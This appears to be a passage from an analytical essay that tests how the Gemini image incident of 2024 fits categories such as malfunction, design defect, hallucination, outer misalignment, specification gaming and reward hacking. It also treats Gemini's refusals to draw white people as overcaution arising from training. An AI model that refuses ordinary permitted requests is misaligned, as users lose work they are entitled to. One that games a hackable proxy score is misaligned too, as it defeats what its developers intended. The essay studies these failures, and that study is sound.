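*On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) gives the philosophical version of this argument. It distinguishes a type, such as a model of car, from its tokens, the individual cars. A token dysfunctions when it does its job less reliably or less well than one can justifiably expect of its type. The paper's example is a starter motor with a few missing teeth, which usually starts the car but occasionally fails because the gap lines up with the flywheel. The motor is dysfunctional because others of its type have all their teeth.

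Copies of a program don't wear out. Unless a hardware fault, such as a scratched disc, corrupts an instruction, every copy carries out the same instructions and works equally well. Floridi and colleagues imagine a program meant to multiply two numbers but accidentally written to add them. Given 3 and 4, every copy returns 7 instead of 12. They would judge each copy against addition, which it performs perfectly, so the designer made a mistake but the program hasn't malfunctioned.

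Google's rewriter looks much like this program if Google left the exception out of its instructions. In that case, Google wanted a rule that varied race unless the subject determined it, but wrote one that varied race unless the user stated it. A narrow test could miss either error. A tester who tried only 2 and 2 would get 4 from either operation, and one who tried only "someone walking a dog" would get a range of people from either rule.

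Floridi and colleagues also allow a second kind of malfunction, called misfunction, in which a product does its job but has an avoidable harmful side effect. One gas range cooked food properly but tended to scorch the kitchen floor because it lacked an adequate heat shield beneath the oven. No part had broken, but the whole type misfunctioned because it was poorly designed, and the maker of such a product has to recall the model rather than repair one oven. Pollution from ordinary petrol cars isn't a misfunction as long as no comparable car can avoid it.

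A type of software misfunctions only if using it typically produces a side effect, the side effect gives people a reason not to use it, and a comparable product without the side effect is possible in principle. Gemini plausibly meets all three conditions for historical requests. Its lack of an exception for these requests resembles the missing heat shield, and according to Ars Technica, OpenAI's rewriter already avoided most such pictures. Adobe's and Meta's similar errors don't excuse Google, because one better alternative is enough to meet the third condition.

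The soldier's race is less clearly a side effect. If Gemini's job was to draw a German soldier, historical accuracy might be a limit on how it should do the job, like the requirement that an oven not burn the floor. But if its job was to draw what the user asked for, it didn't do the job. Floridi and colleagues would then call the type badly designed, as they would a pen that doesn't write. They doubt that even type misfunction is a genuine malfunction of software, because it is always due to an error in the design or specification.

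De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reply that this argument depends on the false assumptions that engineers completely control what a machine does through the software they write and that software is a self-contained unit. Modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and creating and running it involves many other people and processes. A product can therefore perform badly without a hardware failure or a design error. De Haas and Houkes argue that there is generally no single clear answer to what failed and who could have foreseen it.

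Their reply is particularly strong for a trained model, because nobody at Google wrote the numbers inside the rewriter. Suppose the rewriter learned from examples, as Solana's sources claimed, and failed to pick up an exception for history that the examples included. Floridi and colleagues could still blame the design, because Google chose the examples and the training method. But "design" would then include everything that affects the output, and software would satisfy its design by definition. The reply is much weaker if Google simply wrote a bad sentence, because someone could have read the sentence and seen what was missing.

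A simpler problem with using this theory to argue that Gemini didn't malfunction is that, by the same reasoning, a banking program that loses deposits because of a bug hasn't malfunctioned either. The theory therefore reveals little about Gemini in particular, though Floridi and colleagues also conclude from it that only the designer can be held responsible for a design error.

### Hazards without a broken part

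Carmakers had a practical reason to deal with products that do harm while working as designed. Their main safety standard for electronic systems, ISO 26262, defines malfunctioning behaviour as a failure or unintended behaviour "with respect to its design intent". *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that this definition implicitly assumes that a car will be safe if it works exactly as designed.

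They give the example of a carmaker that programmed its driving system to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour, in violation of traffic laws. A car that did this was working as designed, but the behavior still led to a safety recall. The American road safety regulator counts a design defect as a safety defect if it can link the defect to a pattern of accidents or other losses.

A second standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that can arise without any of the faults covered by ISO 26262. It attributes them to "functional insufficiencies", which can be gaps in the specification or limits on what the technology can do. A gap in the specification causes dangerous behaviour only when a triggering condition activates it, much as an input activates a dormant fault. In one of ISO's examples, the specification leaves out an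 uncommon road sign, so the car can't handle that sign properly.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, explain how such a gap can then lead to an accident. The behaviour is harmful only in some circumstances, and even then somebody may be able to prevent the harm. The missing exception fits this sequence quite well.

| Step | A car and an uncommon stop sign | Gemini and the soldier |
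|---|---|---|
| Insufficiency of specification | The rules omit the sign | The instruction omits historical subjects |
| Triggering condition | The car approaches the sign | A user asks for a German soldier in 1943 |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car drives on | Gemini draws soldiers of several races |
| Circumstances that allow harm | Another car is crossing | Someone is offended or believes the picture |
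| Chance to prevent it | The other driver brakes | The user spots the error and discards the picture |

This is only an analogy, because the car standards define "harm" as physical injury, and a false picture doesn't injure anybody. But the category has an advantage over the philosophical one, because it doesn't depend on how literally the rewriter obeyed. If Google left out the exception, the specification was insufficient. If Google included it and the rewriter couldn't learn it, the rewriter's performance was probably insufficient, like that of an obstacle detector that misses too many obstacles. ISO 21448 covers both cases and explicitly includes the shortcomings of machine learning.

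ISO 21448 uses "intended" in nearly the opposite sense to Avižienis and colleagues. It defines "intended functionality" as "specified functionality", so a car with a bad specification may be doing exactly what its makers intended. For Avižienis and colleagues, the intended function is what the specification is supposed to describe, and the specification may be wrong. "Gemini did not do what Google intended" can therefore be true under one definition and false under the other.

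ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults, but keeps the two separate because engineers need different measures for each. Checking a system against its specification won't reveal a gap in the specification, so engineers also have to look for situations nobody has thought of. For Google, this would have meant trying many kinds of request and looking at the pictures. Koopman and Widen object that ISO still assumes a maker can write a complete enough specification before release. That assumption is optimistic for a car on public roads, and probably more so for an image generator whose users can ask for any group of people from any period.

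### Design defects and manufacturing defects

American product liability law makes a similar distinction. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk and the product isn't reasonably safe without it. For example, an oven built without the heat shield shown in its drawings has a manufacturing defect, but if the drawings never included a shield, every oven has a design defect.

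The missing exception is like the shield that was never in the drawings. A maker can't answer a design defect claim by proving that the product followed its design, because the claim is about the design itself. The main question would be whether Google had a reasonable alternative. It probably did, since OpenAI was using a similar technique with fewer historical errors. The risk was also fairly easy to foresee, because short, ordinary requests produced the pictures.

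A prompt rewriter that had failed to learn an exception would be harder to classify. It would depart from Google's intended design, as a product with a manufacturing defect does, but every copy would have the same flaw, which is typical of a design defect. A lawyer can usually compare a faulty oven with a good one or with the design drawings, but a trained model has no good copy, and in place of drawings it has training examples that may support more than one rule.

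The pictures would have been a poor basis for a product liability lawsuit. Product liability mostly compensates people for physical injury and damaged property, and American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. The law is more useful here for its concept of a defect, because a product can be defective even if it works exactly as its maker designed it.

### The comparison with hallucination

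Google's own explanation suggests another category, hallucination. After giving his two causes, Raghavan wrote that hallucinations are "a known challenge with all LLMs", instances where "the AI just gets things wrong". He didn't say outright that the soldiers were hallucinations, but a reader could easily take them for an example.

By Prabhakar Raghavan's description of hallucinations, the images would count as hallucinations, but so would almost any other wrong output. For them to count in the narrower sense, where a model fills a gap in its information, Gemini would have to have drawn the wrong soldiers because its models lacked information about who had served in the German army.

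The evidence suggests that a lack of historical knowledge didn't cause the failure. Tom's Guide got historically accurate pictures of medieval England when it used Imagen 2 through a different Google tool. Gemini's language model gave Fairchild Semiconductor the correct number of founders, eight, but invented a balance of genders for them. The UCLA experiment is more direct evidence, though it tested other companies' models. A diversity instruction made DALL·E 3 less accurate. The instruction can't have removed historical knowledge from the model, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the drop in accuracy, though it might explain some of the errors DALL·E 3 made without the instruction.

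One result from that experiment seems to favour the comparison, because supplying facts from Wikipedia, a common treatment for hallucination, restored the lost accuracy. But the facts could have helped by filling gaps in the model's knowledge, by counteracting the diversity instruction, or both. More knowledge wouldn't have helped when the model already had the history right and followed the instruction anyway.

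The term "hallucination" fits some of Gemini's explanations for refusing requests, such as the claim that no single photo captured all the Founding Fathers, better than it fits the images of soldiers. Those images came from a pipeline that changed the request before the image model received it. Even an image model that could depict the Wehrmacht with perfect accuracy would have drawn a Black soldier if its prompt described one.

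The choice of word affects whom people blame and what they expect to happen next. If the pictures were hallucinations, every developer of language models has the same problem, and users have to wait for better models. If an instruction caused them, Google added that instruction itself and could remove it.

### Current categories of AI risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Users could get the soldier pictures without bad intentions, so malicious use doesn't fit. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI across society, and the main examples are effects on jobs and human autonomy. A chatbot that gradually gave millions of people a false idea of history might belong in that category, but most of the complaints in 2024 were about particular pictures.

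That leaves malfunctions, which the experts divide into reliability challenges and loss of control. Google switched off Gemini's pictures of people within days of the outcry, so it hadn't lost control. The case would almost certainly count as a reliability challenge, alongside fabricated information, flawed code and misleading advice. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises malfunctions as risks that "arise from failures of AI systems". The classification again depends on what counts as a failure, and the broad definition from Avižienis and colleagues is the one that covers Gemini's pictures of soldiers.

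Gemini's images of soldiers fit awkwardly among the other reliability challenges in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. According to the report, current techniques can reduce failure rates, though not far enough for many high-stakes uses. That makes sense for flawed code, which a more capable model should write less often. But a more capable model may do worse with a bad instruction, because it follows its prompts more closely. Gemini's failure better fits what the report calls the "evaluation gap", where pre-release tests tend to be a poor guide to how a system performs in real use.

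*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* divides the development of a trustworthy system into stages, which helps separate the possible causes. The first stage, specification and validation, is about "defining the system's purpose", and is followed by building the system and then verifying it. If Google never wrote the exception, the mistake happened in the first stage, and verification against Google's own instructions would have missed it. If the rewriter failed to learn the exception, the mistake happened during building, and verification should have caught it.

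The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, includes Ars Technica's article among 35 reports on incident 645, which it titles "Seeming Pattern of Gemini Bias and Sociotechnical Training Failures Harm Google's Reputation". The word "sociotechnical" sensibly attributes the failure to both people and software, but "training" is more specific than the evidence supports. The Ars Technica article describes words inserted into prompts and compares this with system prompts, which involve no training. The only harm the title mentions is to Google's reputation, which would have suffered whether or not any part of Gemini had departed from its design.

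## Whether it was outer misalignment

An engineer can call Gemini's missing exception for historical subjects a design error without knowing which part of the system lacked it. Most AI alignment theorists would need to know that to classify the case, because their definitions depend on whether the fault lies in the training objective, the goal the system learned, or something else. Commentators in 2024 used the word "misalignment" much more freely.

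### The case for calling it misalignment

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Google had released a frontier model "while obviously misaligned". His main evidence was that ordinary requests exposed the problem, without obscure edge cases or tricks to get around Gemini's safeguards, so whatever checks Google ran had failed at the most basic level. He considered this error fairly harmless, but thought the same kind of error could be catastrophic in other circumstances. He also thought it was easy to make, since a developer starts with a model that is biased one way, pushes it the other way and hopes that the two biases cancel out.

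Mowshowitz expected people to object that the team in charge got what it had asked for. He gave the team the benefit of the doubt and assumed it hadn't meant things to go this far. In his view, the team may have wanted something very different from what was good for Google's shareholders or users, but the result was also very different from what the team wanted. He argued that if the result was intentional, that was an important failure too, because knowing how to align a system doesn't help if the people choosing its aims choose unwisely or don't think through what they are asking for.

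Only the first half supports a charge of outer misalignment, and the soldier pictures fit it well. The second half is about whether the developer's aims were good, and a system can be perfectly aligned with bad aims. Mowshowitz needed both halves because, as he wrote in *The Gemini Incident Continues*, we may never know how much of what Google did was accidental.

His phrase "frontier model" is also slightly inaccurate for the pictures, because the fault was probably in the prompt rewriter, not in the large model that Google was promoting. The phrase fits the refusals better, since the main language model probably produced those.

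Alberto Romero called the episode specification gaming, "a particular case of AI misalignment", in The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini Anti-Whiteness Disaster Is a Cautionary Tale About... Gaming?* He guessed that Google had fine-tuned Gemini with human feedback and probably added a system prompt. He also guessed that nobody had considered that Gemini would "obediently" apply the same instructions to medieval British kings. Romero thought people could argue about whether to prioritise diversity, but that nobody, including Google, wants to be wrong about history.

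He grouped Gemini with a chess robot that breaks a finger because it isn't prepared for an unexpected movement, and a car on autopilot that hits a truck it didn't detect. His category seems too broad, because the car has a perception problem that a better-written objective wouldn't fix.

Google's product lead, Jack Krawczyk, also used the word "alignment". In a statement that VentureBeat's *Google Gemini's wokeness sparks debate over AI censorship* printed in full, he called the promised tuning "part of the alignment process - iteration on feedback". He evidently meant the routine work of releasing a product, listening to complaints and adjusting it. He was conceding that Gemini wasn't yet doing what Google wanted, but a company could say the same about any bug, so his choice of word is weak evidence for either side.

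### A sentence or a training objective

Hubinger and colleagues use the term "outer alignment" for a problem that concerns the training objective. Evan Hubinger described it on the AI safety podcast AXRP in 2021 as aligning human goals with the loss function.

If the flaw was a sentence in a system prompt, this definition of outer misalignment doesn't cover it. The language model received the sentence only after training, and the sentence wasn't part of any loss function. Google could have deleted it without changing the training objective.

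The failure caused by the prompt could still count as outer misalignment if the fault lay in the objective used earlier to train the language model to follow instructions. This would be the case if that training rewarded obeying the letter of an instruction when developers wanted the model to serve the instruction's purpose. A model that scored perfectly on such an objective would still apply a carelessly worded instruction to a request for Wehrmacht soldiers. But nobody outside Google knows what the training rewarded, and developers do want a fair amount of literal obedience.

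Fine-tuning is more complicated. In the 2020 post *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Hubinger made the definition more exact:

*An objective r is outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on r is intent aligned.*

A model is "intent aligned" if, roughly, pursuing its apparent goal without mistakes would not lead it to do things people judge to be bad. A model that performs "optimally" is assumed to have had perfect training and infinite data, so it gives the best-scoring answer to every input it receives, including those after release. Applying this to Gemini means asking which rewrite of the 1943 soldier request would have scored best on the objective, even if no such request was in the training set.

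In Solana's account, the training examples came from a language model prompted with a preamble about diversity. If so, the best-scoring rewrite of the soldier prompt is whatever that model would have written.

| What went wrong | Best-scoring rewrite of the soldier request | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| The preamble had no exception for history | Soldiers of several races | Outer misalignment |
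| The preamble had one, but the model writing the examples ignored it | Soldiers of several races | Outer misalignment |
| The examples followed the exception, but the rewriter didn't learn it | The request, unchanged | Not outer misalignment |
| The exception would have been followed, but too few historical examples were written | The request, unchanged | Not outer misalignment |

In the last two rows, a perfectly trained rewriter would have left the soldier prompt unchanged. The objective was therefore sound, and the fault was in what the rewriter learned from it. Hubinger calls this a failure of "objective robustness".

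Under this definition, whether the soldiers are a case of outer misalignment depends, rather awkwardly, on how Google used a preamble without the exception. They are if Google used it to generate training examples for the rewriter, but not if Google gave it directly to the rewriter as a system prompt, although the omission and the pictures are the same. A defender of the definition could answer that the repairs differ, because Google could edit a prompt in a minute, but to fix the training it would have to generate new examples and retrain the rewriter.

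It also isn't clear that a fine-tuning objective has a best answer for requests outside its training set. A commenter on the post pointed out that a model could get a perfect score on a finite set of examples by memorising them, without that determining how it handles a new request. Hubinger conceded that where the original reward function isn't well defined over the whole world, outer alignment "starts breaking down as a concept". An objective built from a few thousand rewrites of requests for mechanics and dog walkers may not be well defined when a user asks about 1943. The case for the first two rows is therefore strongest if the examples included historical groups of the wrong races.

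### What the rewriter was trying to do

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, uses a definition that doesn't mention training. In a second interview on AXRP (2021), he said that a system is intent aligned if it is trying to do what we want it to do, and misaligned if it isn't. (This is close to Hubinger's use of the phrase but puts more weight on motive.)

Christiano had set out the idea in 2018 with the example of an assistant who thinks their employer likes apples and buys some, when the employer actually prefers oranges. Christiano calls the assistant aligned because they are trying to do what the employer wants and are only wrong about what that is. Better knowledge would make the assistant more useful but not more aligned.

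If the rewriter added "Asian woman" to the soldier request because the diversity instruction suggested that Google wanted this, its mistake would be like buying apples in the earlier example. On Christiano's definition, the rewriter would still be aligned. It would be misaligned if it pursued variety even when it had every reason to think that Google didn't want it.

A small model trained only to rewrite prompts may not fit either description. It may have learned only to add certain words to certain kinds of request, with no representation of Google's wishes. Christiano allows for this, noting that alignment becomes hard to talk about at very low levels of capability, and that it isn't clear how to apply words like "intention" to an AI system.

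Gemini's description of the Fairchild founders suggests that its language model had some of the historical facts and overrode them. But having such facts doesn't settle the matter, because information about who founded a company is different from information that Google would want the description to match.

A developer could test this by telling the rewriter what the company wants, for example by adding the exception for historical subjects that Ars Technica suggested as a fix. If the rewriter then stops altering the soldier request, the earlier error seems to have come from missing information about what the company wanted. If it still alters the request, something other than the developer's wishes is causing the changes, perhaps a habit from fine-tuning that an added instruction can't override.

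As I read Christiano, the soldier pictures would be either an honest error or a case too simple to call misalignment. The wishes that count here are those of the operator, Google. Users who wanted something Google didn't would have a different complaint.

### Whether anything was gamed

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as meeting the letter of an objective without achieving the intended result. Romero quoted this definition and wrote that this was exactly what had happened to Gemini. If Google's instruction was to vary the race of everyone whose race the user hadn't stated, he is right that Gemini followed its wording.

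In the examples that come with the definition, though, the student or agent also finds an easier way to gain a score. Krakovna and colleagues repeatedly describe this as exploiting a loophole. A student who wants a good mark copies the homework instead of learning the material. A simulated boat that gets points for hitting green blocks along a race course goes in circles hitting the same blocks and never finishes.

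The rewriter had no easier option, because adding "Asian woman" to a request for a soldier takes as much work as adding it to a request for a mechanic. If the instruction was in a system prompt, the rewriter also had no score to raise.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, make the role of the score explicit. They call the true reward *R* and the imperfect stand-in that the developer actually uses *R̃*. The stand-in is "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. Writing *J* for the expected true reward and *J̃* for the expected stand-in, the condition for any two ways of behaving, *π* and *π′*, is:

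*if J̃(π′) > J̃(π), then J(π′) ≥ J(π)*

In a hypothetical set of 100 requests, 90 leave race open and 10 are like the one for the soldier. The stand-in counts how many of the 100 get a range of people. The true reward counts how many of the 90 get a range, plus how many of the 10 get an accurate image.

| Behaviour | Stand-in | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never vary anyone | 0 | 10 |
| Vary only the open requests | 90 | 100 |
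| Vary everyone | 100 | 90 |

A count of diverse pictures is a hackable stand-in, because going from the second row to the third raises it and lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues argue against the idea that a developer can avoid this by leaving terms out of the reward, and a diversity count that omits accuracy is a simple example of why.

The table also suggests how the problem could have escaped notice. If Google began with a model that never varied the people it depicted, the blanket rule would have raised the true reward from 10 to 90. Someone comparing the two systems would have seen a large improvement, and would have found the fault only by looking at the ten historical requests separately.

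But gaming requires both a hackable score and something that pushes the system towards a higher score. Human feedback, which was Romero's guess, would have done that if Google's raters had preferred diverse pictures and training had then moved Gemini from the second row to the third. In Solana's account, the rewriter learned by imitating examples, which fits less well. If the cause was a plain system prompt, nothing was pushing the system towards a higher score, so "gaming" is the wrong word.

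Krakovna and colleagues do describe the likely cause. They write that designers make unstated false assumptions about the world because the relevant details "simply never occurred to the designer". The missing exception could easily have arisen this way, even if nothing exploited it.

### Google DeepMind's criteria

In a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues use "specification gaming" more broadly. They say it occurs when the specification used to design a system is flawed, for instance because the training data give the system incentives its designers wouldn't want. They don't require a loophole. By this definition, Romero's label is right if the fault was in the fine-tuning data.

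The paper's distinction between misalignment and mistakes is harder to apply. According to its summary, the distinction depends on whether the system knew it was causing harm. The rewriter can hardly have known that, so the images of soldiers seem to count as a mistake.

The detailed definition reverses that. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that it relies on "a very expansive notion of what it means to know something", and the main text replaces knowledge with a test of where the cause lies. Behaviour is misaligned if the system causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training process. The system doesn't have to be able to state the factor. It is enough that researchers could train a probe (a small program that reads a model's internal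 activity) to detect it.

An extrinsic reason lies in the outside world. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI system that jokes about death to a user at a funeral. The joke would normally be funny, and nobody had told the system about the funeral, so this is a mistake.

Gemini would have made a mistake of that kind if a user had asked for "a soldier", received a picture of a Black woman in modern uniform, and only then explained that it was for a school display about the Wehrmacht. The user who typed "a German soldier from 1943" had supplied all the relevant information, and the picture went wrong because of something Google had put into the system. Google's designers would almost certainly not have endorsed that as a reason for drawing the soldier that way, so the soldier pictures are misalignment by the paper's own test.

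The paper's examples of misaligned systems include software that rejects loan applications from minority groups too often, because part of the model changes its evaluation according to the applicant's protected status. If that software counts as misaligned without having a plan or any awareness of its bias, a prompt rewriter that adds the wrong words should count too.

The classification is more certain for some causes than for others. Shah and colleagues divide intrinsic reasons into incorrect inputs to the training process and flawed "cognition" in the model. Bad training pairs clearly belong to the first group. A sentence in a system prompt doesn't quite fit either group, although a prompt that Google attached to every request is part of "the AI system" on any natural reading.

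The other difficulty is that Shah and colleagues attribute mistakes to a lack of capabilities or information. They cite the AI system that failed to recognise a sarcastic post and recommended putting glue on pizza to make the cheese stick. That failure was also internal to the system. If the rewriter was too weak to recognise that "1943" mattered, the images of soldiers were a similar mistake, and the two categories overlap. Shah and colleagues say that their categories can overlap, and their paper is about much more severe harms, so they had little reason to settle a case like this one.

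They do offer a practical principle that fits Gemini well. They write that an overseer could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the system "knew" when it produced an output and still correctly endorsed that output. A reviewer at Google who saw the rewritten soldier prompt could have rejected it without knowing how the rewriter worked.

### Why instructions leave things out

Any instruction about how to depict people would have omitted something. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare the developer of an AI system to someone drafting a contract. Economists and lawyers have long accepted that it is usually impossible to write a complete contract, which would specify what should happen in every possible state of the world. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties don't mean it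 to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" lists reasons why contracts have gaps and matches them with reasons why developers specify rewards wrongly. Several could apply to Google. Its staff may not have thought of historical subjects, or may have decided that working out the right treatment for each was too much work. They may have been unable to build a rewriter that reliably recognised when a prompt's historical setting determined how the people should look. Or they may have planned to fill the gaps later, as people do when they sign a short contract and expect to renegotiate. Krawczyk's "iteration on feedback" sounds like this last reason, though he wrote it after the complaints had started.

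Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also use a result from economics about jobs with several parts. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A flat salary can work better. Diversity in pictures is likewise easier to measure than accuracy about every group in history. A company that rewards diversity may therefore lose some accuracy, and a weaker push for diversity might have served Google better than a strong one with exceptions.

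People manage with incomplete contracts because they fill the gaps themselves. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow the example of a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. A vase appears in its path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward includes no penalty for breaking it. A human worker under the same contract would walk around the vase. The worker knows the agreement has implied terms, and that anyone who broke the vase could expect to pay for the damage, lose the job or at least feel ashamed.

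If an illustrator at Google had a standing instruction to "show a range of people" and was asked to draw a German soldier of 1943, the illustrator would assume the instruction didn't apply, or would ask. Gemini's prompt rewriter had the same instruction, or something like it, and applied it anyway.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't think developers can solve this by building a fixed set of norms into the system, because the right answer changes with the setting. If the boxes contain medical equipment that patients urgently need, nobody will care about the vase. They want systems that can consult the norms around them as people do.

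"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" concludes that misspecification "is not an accident; it is routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". This explains why Google's instruction had a gap, but it doesn't excuse this particular one. People who draft contracts can't foresee every event, but Google could have found this problem in an afternoon by asking Gemini for pictures of Vikings.

### A more capable Gemini

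The definitions disagree partly because two different kinds of failure produce the same picture. One way to tell them apart is to imagine a more capable system following the same instruction and ask whether the result would be closer to what the developer wants or further from it.

If Gemini's objective was badly set, a more capable system should produce results further from what Google intended. Krakovna and colleagues write that when a specification is slightly wrong, a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm stays closer because it can't find that solution. If the failure was a mistake, greater capability should instead bring the results closer to what Google intended. Shah and colleagues say that making systems more capable is a major part of reducing mistakes.

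For the 1943 soldier, the answer depends on which part of Gemini improves. Say that a user gets four pictures and the rewriter would add unsuitable words to three of the four prompts. Let *f* be the chance that the image model actually draws what the added words describe, and *u* the chance that the rewriter recognises that the instruction doesn't apply and leaves the request alone. The expected number of wrong pictures is:

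*wrong pictures = 3 × f × (1 − u)*

A weak image model might ignore the added words 40% of the time. With a rewriter that never makes an exception, *f* is 0.6 and *u* is 0, and the user gets 1.8 wrong soldiers on average. An image model that follows every word raises the average to 3, so the better model produces a worse result, as with a mis-set objective. The UCLA researchers found some evidence of this, since a diversity instruction reduced DALL·E 3's accuracy more than the older Stable Diffusion's.

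Suppose the rewriter is improved instead, so that nine times out of ten it infers why a developer would want varied pictures and recognizes that a racially mixed Wehrmacht doesn't serve that purpose. With the same excellent image model, the expected number of wrong soldiers falls from 3 to 0.3. The instruction is no better, but the rewriter now supplies the implied term, as the illustrator would.

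This second answer needs more than knowledge, because a model can get the history right and still follow the diversity instruction, as the UCLA experiment showed. A rewriter with perfect knowledge could therefore have a low *u*.

The effect of making the rewriter more capable depends on how Google trained it. If it learned from examples that included racially mixed Vikings, a more capable rewriter would copy the error more faithfully. If it was trained to raise a diversity score, greater capability would make the results even worse. It might learn to put one person of each group into every platoon because the score rewards that. If it was a general language model reading a written instruction, it would probably do better as it became more capable, provided that its developer had trained it to follow the purpose of its instructions.

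The test's results therefore tend to match Hubinger's definition. As the system becomes more capable, the image of the soldier gets worse if the flaw is in what training rewards, but better if the flaw is in a prompt that the system has to interpret. This is a reason to take the distinction between prompts and training seriously, even though users can't see it in the pictures.

Nobody outside Google can run the test on Gemini's real instruction, but a rough version would be easy to run. A researcher could write a rule like the one OpenAI published in 2022, give it to language models of increasing capability, and count how often each adds a race to requests for soldiers, Vikings and popes. If the count fell steadily as the models improved, the purpose-reading answer would seem right for written instructions in general.

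### The refusals as a separate case

Gemini's refusals to draw white people need their own classification. Raghavan attributed them to a separate cause, saying the model had become more cautious than Google intended. Training probably contributed to the refusals.

The refusals could be a case of inner misalignment. Perhaps Google trained Gemini to refuse hateful requests, and the examples that mentioned white people were mostly about white supremacy. Refusing hateful requests and refusing requests that mention white people would then have earned nearly the same score in training. The difference would have appeared when somebody made a harmless request, such as for a picture of a white couple.

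Hubinger and colleagues would call the refusals "pseudo-alignment" if the model searched for outputs that met an internal goal, but there is no evidence that Gemini did this. A learned association between a word and a refusal would be enough to explain them. Hubinger's 2020 post uses "inner alignment" only for models that search in this way and calls the wider problem objective robustness, so in his terms the refusals were probably a failure of objective robustness. Shah and colleagues would call them goal misgeneralisation, which doesn't require an internal search.

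Hubinger's post also separates a model that pursues the wrong goal from one that pursues the right goal badly. A model whose goal was to refuse only hateful requests, but which couldn't recognise them, would have the second problem. One commenter on the post doubted that the two are clearly distinct, and the refusals support that doubt. Gemini fluently refused to draw the white couple and drew the Black one without difficulty. This looks like competent pursuit of a bad rule, but it could equally have been poor judgement about which requests were hateful.

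All this assumes that Google's examples were right. Mowshowitz thought that Google had trained Gemini to classify a large group of request types as harmful. If those types included requests for ordinary pictures of white people, the training rewarded Gemini for refusing them. Since Google didn't want those refusals, they would be outer misalignment. If a written rule caused the refusals instead, they are like the soldier images in the version where the prompt caused them, and neither term strictly applies.

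I think the first of these explanations is the most likely, mainly because Raghavan said the model became more cautious over time. If so, the two halves of the Gemini incident were different kinds of failure, and Mowshowitz's phrase "obviously misaligned" covered both.

### Whether the word then covers every design error

A definition of misalignment that includes the soldiers seems to include far too much. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield count a system as misaligned whenever it acts on a reward that differs from the true welfare of the relevant people, and they include algorithmic bias and the choice of whose preferences to serve. By a similarly loose standard, a calculator that adds when its designer meant it to multiply is misaligned. If every product that disappoints its designer is misaligned, "misaligned" means no more than "badly designed".

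Some alignment researchers also worry about how such usage affects their field. Stephen Casper, in *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, quotes Christiano's concern that if companies use alignment techniques to make very conservative and inoffensive systems, frustrated users may associate alignment with "making AI systems inoffensive". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, complained that people had already co-opted the word "to mean systems that scold users", a meaning that Gemini's refusals were likely to reinforce.

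Casper agreed with Christiano's worry but disputed the idea that work on long-term dangers is separate from work on present systems. The Gemini case gives him some support. Google had to turn a vague wish into something a model would act on, as developers of much more powerful systems will have to, and it got a result it didn't want from requests it hadn't considered. But this shared difficulty doesn't make their failures equally serious, and nothing in the soldier pictures suggests a system working against its makers.

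Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept part of the objection. They say misalignment is sometimes just a designer's error, but they are interested in the gaps that remain after competent people have done their best. Google's gap was a plain error by that standard, since a few ordinary requests exposed it.

The greater-capability test can exclude the calculator. A faster calculator with the same program makes the same error, because nothing in it interprets or pursues anything. But Dorsa Sadigh's self-driving car, which has a rule about avoiding moving objects, would detect more plastic bags if it had sharper sensors, and it would stop for all of them. A broad definition of misalignment could reasonably cover systems like this, where the harm from a bad specification depends on how capable the system is. Both Gemini and the car would then count as misaligned.
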